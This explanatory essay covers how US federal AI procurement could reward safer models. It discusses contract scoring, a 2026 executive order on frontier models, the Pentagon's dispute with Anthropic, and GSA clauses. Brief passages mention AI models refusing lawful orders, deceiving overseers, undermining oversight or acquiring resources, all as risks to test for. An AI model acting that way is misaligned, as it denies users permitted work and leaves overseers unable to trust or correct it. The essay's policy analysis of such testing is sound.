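| Ability (60 points) | 54 | 49 |
| Price (30 points) | 26 | 25 |
| Completed the review (10 points) | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 84 |

Agent B wins because of the review. If the review were worth only five points, Agent A would win by one point. If the review were a minimum requirement, the agency would reject Agent A however good it was otherwise.

If reviewed products get a scoring advantage, the agency can still buy an unreviewed product that is much better than its rivals. A minimum requirement is harder to offset with a better bid, but it gives sellers no reason to exceed it. Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because sellers start to comply before anyone announces a requirement. Agencies can later turn the scored criterion into a minimum requirement.

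### How the terms reach the developer

Agencies often buy AI as part of another product. A contractor might sell an agency a document-search service that runs on another firm's software, which uses a developer's model. The developer may have no federal contract.

Some clauses cover this case explicitly, such as a 2026 Department of Energy clause that applies to subcontractors at every tier. Contractors also have their own reasons to pass terms on. If a contractor certifies that its suppliers report serious incidents, and they don't, it may face a claim under the False Claims Act, which can make it liable for three times the government's losses. It can protect itself by putting the same duty in its contract with the software firm, which then needs the same promise from the developer.

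Tillipman expects contractors to pass on to their suppliers the duties to report incidents, cooperate with audits and keep government data separate. The hospitals in the invoice example needed a similar promise about model updates, but their supplier could not give it unless the developer agreed. A federal contractor also needs the developer's agreement, but can offer much more business in return. Passing terms down also sets requirements for both deployer and developer, which avoids the weakness Laufer and colleagues found in setting a minimum for deployers alone.

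### Whether federal standards spread to other customers

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, such as software that works with programs that read the screen aloud. Sellers had to document that their products complied, and other public bodies and large firms began to ask for the same documents. Tillipman argues that sellers found it cheaper to make every version accessible than to maintain a separate federal one.

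She does not measure this effect, but economists have measured a similar one in construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private environmental standard. Private developers in these cities adopted the standard more often than those in similar cities without the rule. More local building professionals also gained accreditation in it, which gave private customers more experts to hire.

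Federal demand for AI evaluations could also produce trained testers whom hospitals and cities could then use. How much other customers benefited from a federal purchasing rule would depend on which part of the product it changed. A developer that trains a model to stop inventing records will probably sell the improved model to everyone, because training a second one is expensive. Safeguards and terms of use are much cheaper to vary between customers. Anthropic, for example, already had looser terms for national security customers than for the public.

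Two security programmes show how a voluntary standard can become a requirement. FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services, began in 2011 as OMB guidance. It soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information. The Pentagon began to put it into contracts in 2025, after years of industry resistance had narrowed and delayed it. Both processes took more than a decade, and an AI model can become obsolete in far less time.

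Both programmes also spare individual agencies from repeating a security assessment they may lack the expertise to do. But they assess only security, so an agency buying an approved cloud service still has to work out whether it is worth the money.

### Early access to the most capable models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Under the order:

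1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

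The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, a disclaimer that followed a dispute within the industry. The White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony after technology leaders objected, and the version Trump signed 12 days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order. As federal suppliers, they had commercial reasons to cooperate, and Tillipman notes that they could also help write its details.

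Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners until the administration approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these actions made the scheme voluntary in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

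Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. It covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts American models that anyone can download, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). In November the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

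### Risk, performance and value

The order's benchmark measures how dangerous a model could be if hackers used it, not whether the model drafts better letters than an agency's staff or hides its mistakes. A covered model may be more useful than an uncovered one, because the abilities that help hackers also help people who defend computer networks. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate.

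A separate agreement comes closer to value assessment. In March 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's central purchasing. GSA runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try AI systems before adopting them. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will help develop ways to test AI systems' performance, security and functionality in agencies' real work, before and after adoption. GSA promised guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use.

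This could provide much of what a value assessment needs. An agency that processes benefit claims could test an AI agent on its own cases and keep measuring errors once the agent is in use. But when the two organisations announced the agreement, neither mentioned prices, a comparison with current staff or tests for misconduct, and neither said that poor results would stop a purchase. Federal buyers routinely weigh bidders' prices against the quality of their offers, so GSA could add these results to that process.

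By May the centre had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models, some of them unreleased, and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. But a week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. If agencies cannot see the results, they must repeat the work or rely on a developer's word that it took part in an assessment.

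### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to allow "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.

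Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Trump also banned Anthropic's technology across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with the company.

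The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, for instance if a model shut down unexpectedly. Hegseth and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic rejected this, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights.

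Courts have reached different conclusions because Hegseth acted under two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found that the Pentagon had ample grounds to see a security risk and rejected the retaliation claim. That ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

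On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

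A buyer can reasonably pay less for a tool that might refuse to work, or choose a different one. The Pentagon could have measured this risk by testing how often Claude refused lawful orders in realistic exercises. It could also have tested Anthropic's claim about reliability by counting how often the system misidentified a target. These tests would have shown the drawbacks of each side's position, though they would not have settled who should decide how the military uses AI.

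Telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic went far beyond declining to buy. When NICE rejects a drug, patients can still buy it privately, and its maker can still sell other products to the NHS. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the value of its Pentagon contract. A developer that expects such treatment has to consider losing much more than one contract when it decides whether to keep a restriction.

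Anthropic kept its restrictions despite that pressure, so even the US government could not dictate the company's terms. But other developers could see the consequences of refusing. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed an agreement for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

### Similar terms for civilian agencies

During the Pentagon dispute, GSA proposed an AI clause for its own contracts. The March draft required contractors to license AI to the government for "all lawful purposes", according to *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) by EFF, a digital rights group. The draft also prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of the contractor's own policies. EFF objected that companies would have to disable safeguards they considered necessary. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* adds that the draft barred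 foreign AI components and overrode conflicting commercial terms.

Such a clause would reverse the incentive that safety advocates want. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse requests to compile files on people's political opinions. Under the March draft, the developer could have lost federal sales because of that safeguard, even where a rival without it performed no better. Agencies do have a reason to want some such rule, because they cannot plan their work around a supplier that may change its policies at any time. But a contract could address this by listing the refusals in advance and requiring notice of new ones.

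The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also objected, warning that the draft could seriously compromise the government's efforts to adopt AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *ARI Warns GSA Any Lawful Use AI Procurement Stipulation Poses Grave Risks*). GSA revised the clause and issued it as a deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking. The revised clause took effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

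### Payment for "unbiased" answers

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It set out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. Models should be truth-seeking, which includes giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral. OMB followed with a memo on the principles.

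The Department of Energy treats compliance as "material" to whether a company can win a contract and receive payment, and can end the contract if the company does not comply. Its payments depend directly on how a model behaves, as they would in a value assessment for alignment.

An agency could test a model against the truth-seeking principle by, for example, asking it 1,000 factual questions, including some with no known answer, and counting the false statements and invented facts. Neutrality is harder to score because two officials may disagree about whether an answer on immigration is balanced, and a company cannot know in advance which of them will judge its model. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to GSA's revised clause, including its unbiased-AI terms, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*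 (Will, 2026).

A developer that wants to keep its federal business may therefore train its model to satisfy the current administration's idea of neutrality. A later administration could use the same clause to reward different answers, and either administration could claim that it was buying quality.

### Making contracts depend on a safety review

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to use its purchasing power to make AI safer. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026) proposed that developers win federal contracts only after completing a review and receiving approval to release their models.

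The proposal covers developers rather than individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software and computing power around the model. It would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million in the past year on computing to train frontier models, or had at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. CAISI would develop the tests or at least advise on them.

Reviewers would first assess the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The group also suggested testing whether a model deceives its overseers, undermines oversight or acquires resources on its own. If the government adopted those tests, evidence about a model's alignment could become a condition of federal sales. Approval would still cover only safety, so an agency would have to judge separately whether the model was worth buying.

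A contract condition might do little to delay an unsafe model's release to the public. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $50 million a month from federal agencies and their contractors, and $1 billion a month from everyone else. The review finds a fault that takes a month to fix. If the developer postpones the whole release, it loses $1.05 billion. If it releases the model to other customers while it fixes the fault, it loses only $50 million, and the condition protects only federal users during that month.

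It still gives the developer a reason to fix the fault. A $300 million repair would pay for itself after six months of federal sales. The group also wanted other measures, including mandatory reports on some risks, civil penalties enforced by a new office, and incident reporting for both released and unreleased models.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that contracts require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers would then have a financial stake in the quality of the review.

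### Secrecy, politics and capture

A developer cannot easily design a model to meet a standard it has not seen. Some secrecy is necessary, because developers could train models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from published hacking methods. Tillipman accepts this but objects that the June order also keeps the threshold for covered models secret and creates no legal right that companies can enforce. A company may be able to challenge a contract decision without seeing the benchmark that led to it. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method, let accredited outside assessors run tests, and keep only the details of threats classified. NICE similarly publishes its reasoning but not confidential discounts.

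Political misuse is a danger because the same administration controls so many decisions. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other, but offers no evidence that this has happened. A more immediate conflict of interest already exists because the NSA belongs to the Pentagon. A Pentagon official therefore decides whether Anthropic's models are covered while the Pentagon is fighting Anthropic in court.

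Americans for Responsible Innovation anticipated that problem in its May letter. It recommended that reviewers withdraw when their agency is in litigation or a contract dispute with the developer. It also proposed a public catalogue of test methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details, and audits by Congress's watchdog. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), adds prompt court review whenever the government uses emergency powers. These rules would make abuse easier to detect, but they would depend on compliance by the administration they are meant to restrain.

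The largest developers could also shape the standard to suit themselves. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that large companies have seen the secret framework while developers of open models mostly have not. The large companies need to see it because it applies to them, whereas American open models are exempt. But if agencies start giving bidders points for completing the review, an exempt developer could lose contracts because it had no chance to complete it.

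Capture can begin before anyone writes a standard. Sinha (2025), in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, argues that governments often let sellers define the problem as well as the solution. The main example is digital identity, where a few suppliers promoted systems that made surveillance easier, even though more private designs existed. Similarly, an agency that asks AI developers what a safety review should test may get a list of things they already do well. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body that would oversee the auditors of AI developers and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve the body's standards.

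### California relies more on general law

A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, whether or not the state buys from them. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. But none of these laws requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. A purchaser could start with the published frameworks and refuse to buy if the practices they describe are too weak.

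California also has purchasing guidelines for generative AI, which followed a 2023 order from Governor Gavin Newsom. Under these guidelines, state agencies should identify the need before choosing a product, then assess the risks and test the system. An agency that wants to answer benefit claimants faster, for example, would first record how long they wait now and how often staff give them wrong answers. It could then compare the results of any AI system it tried with those figures.
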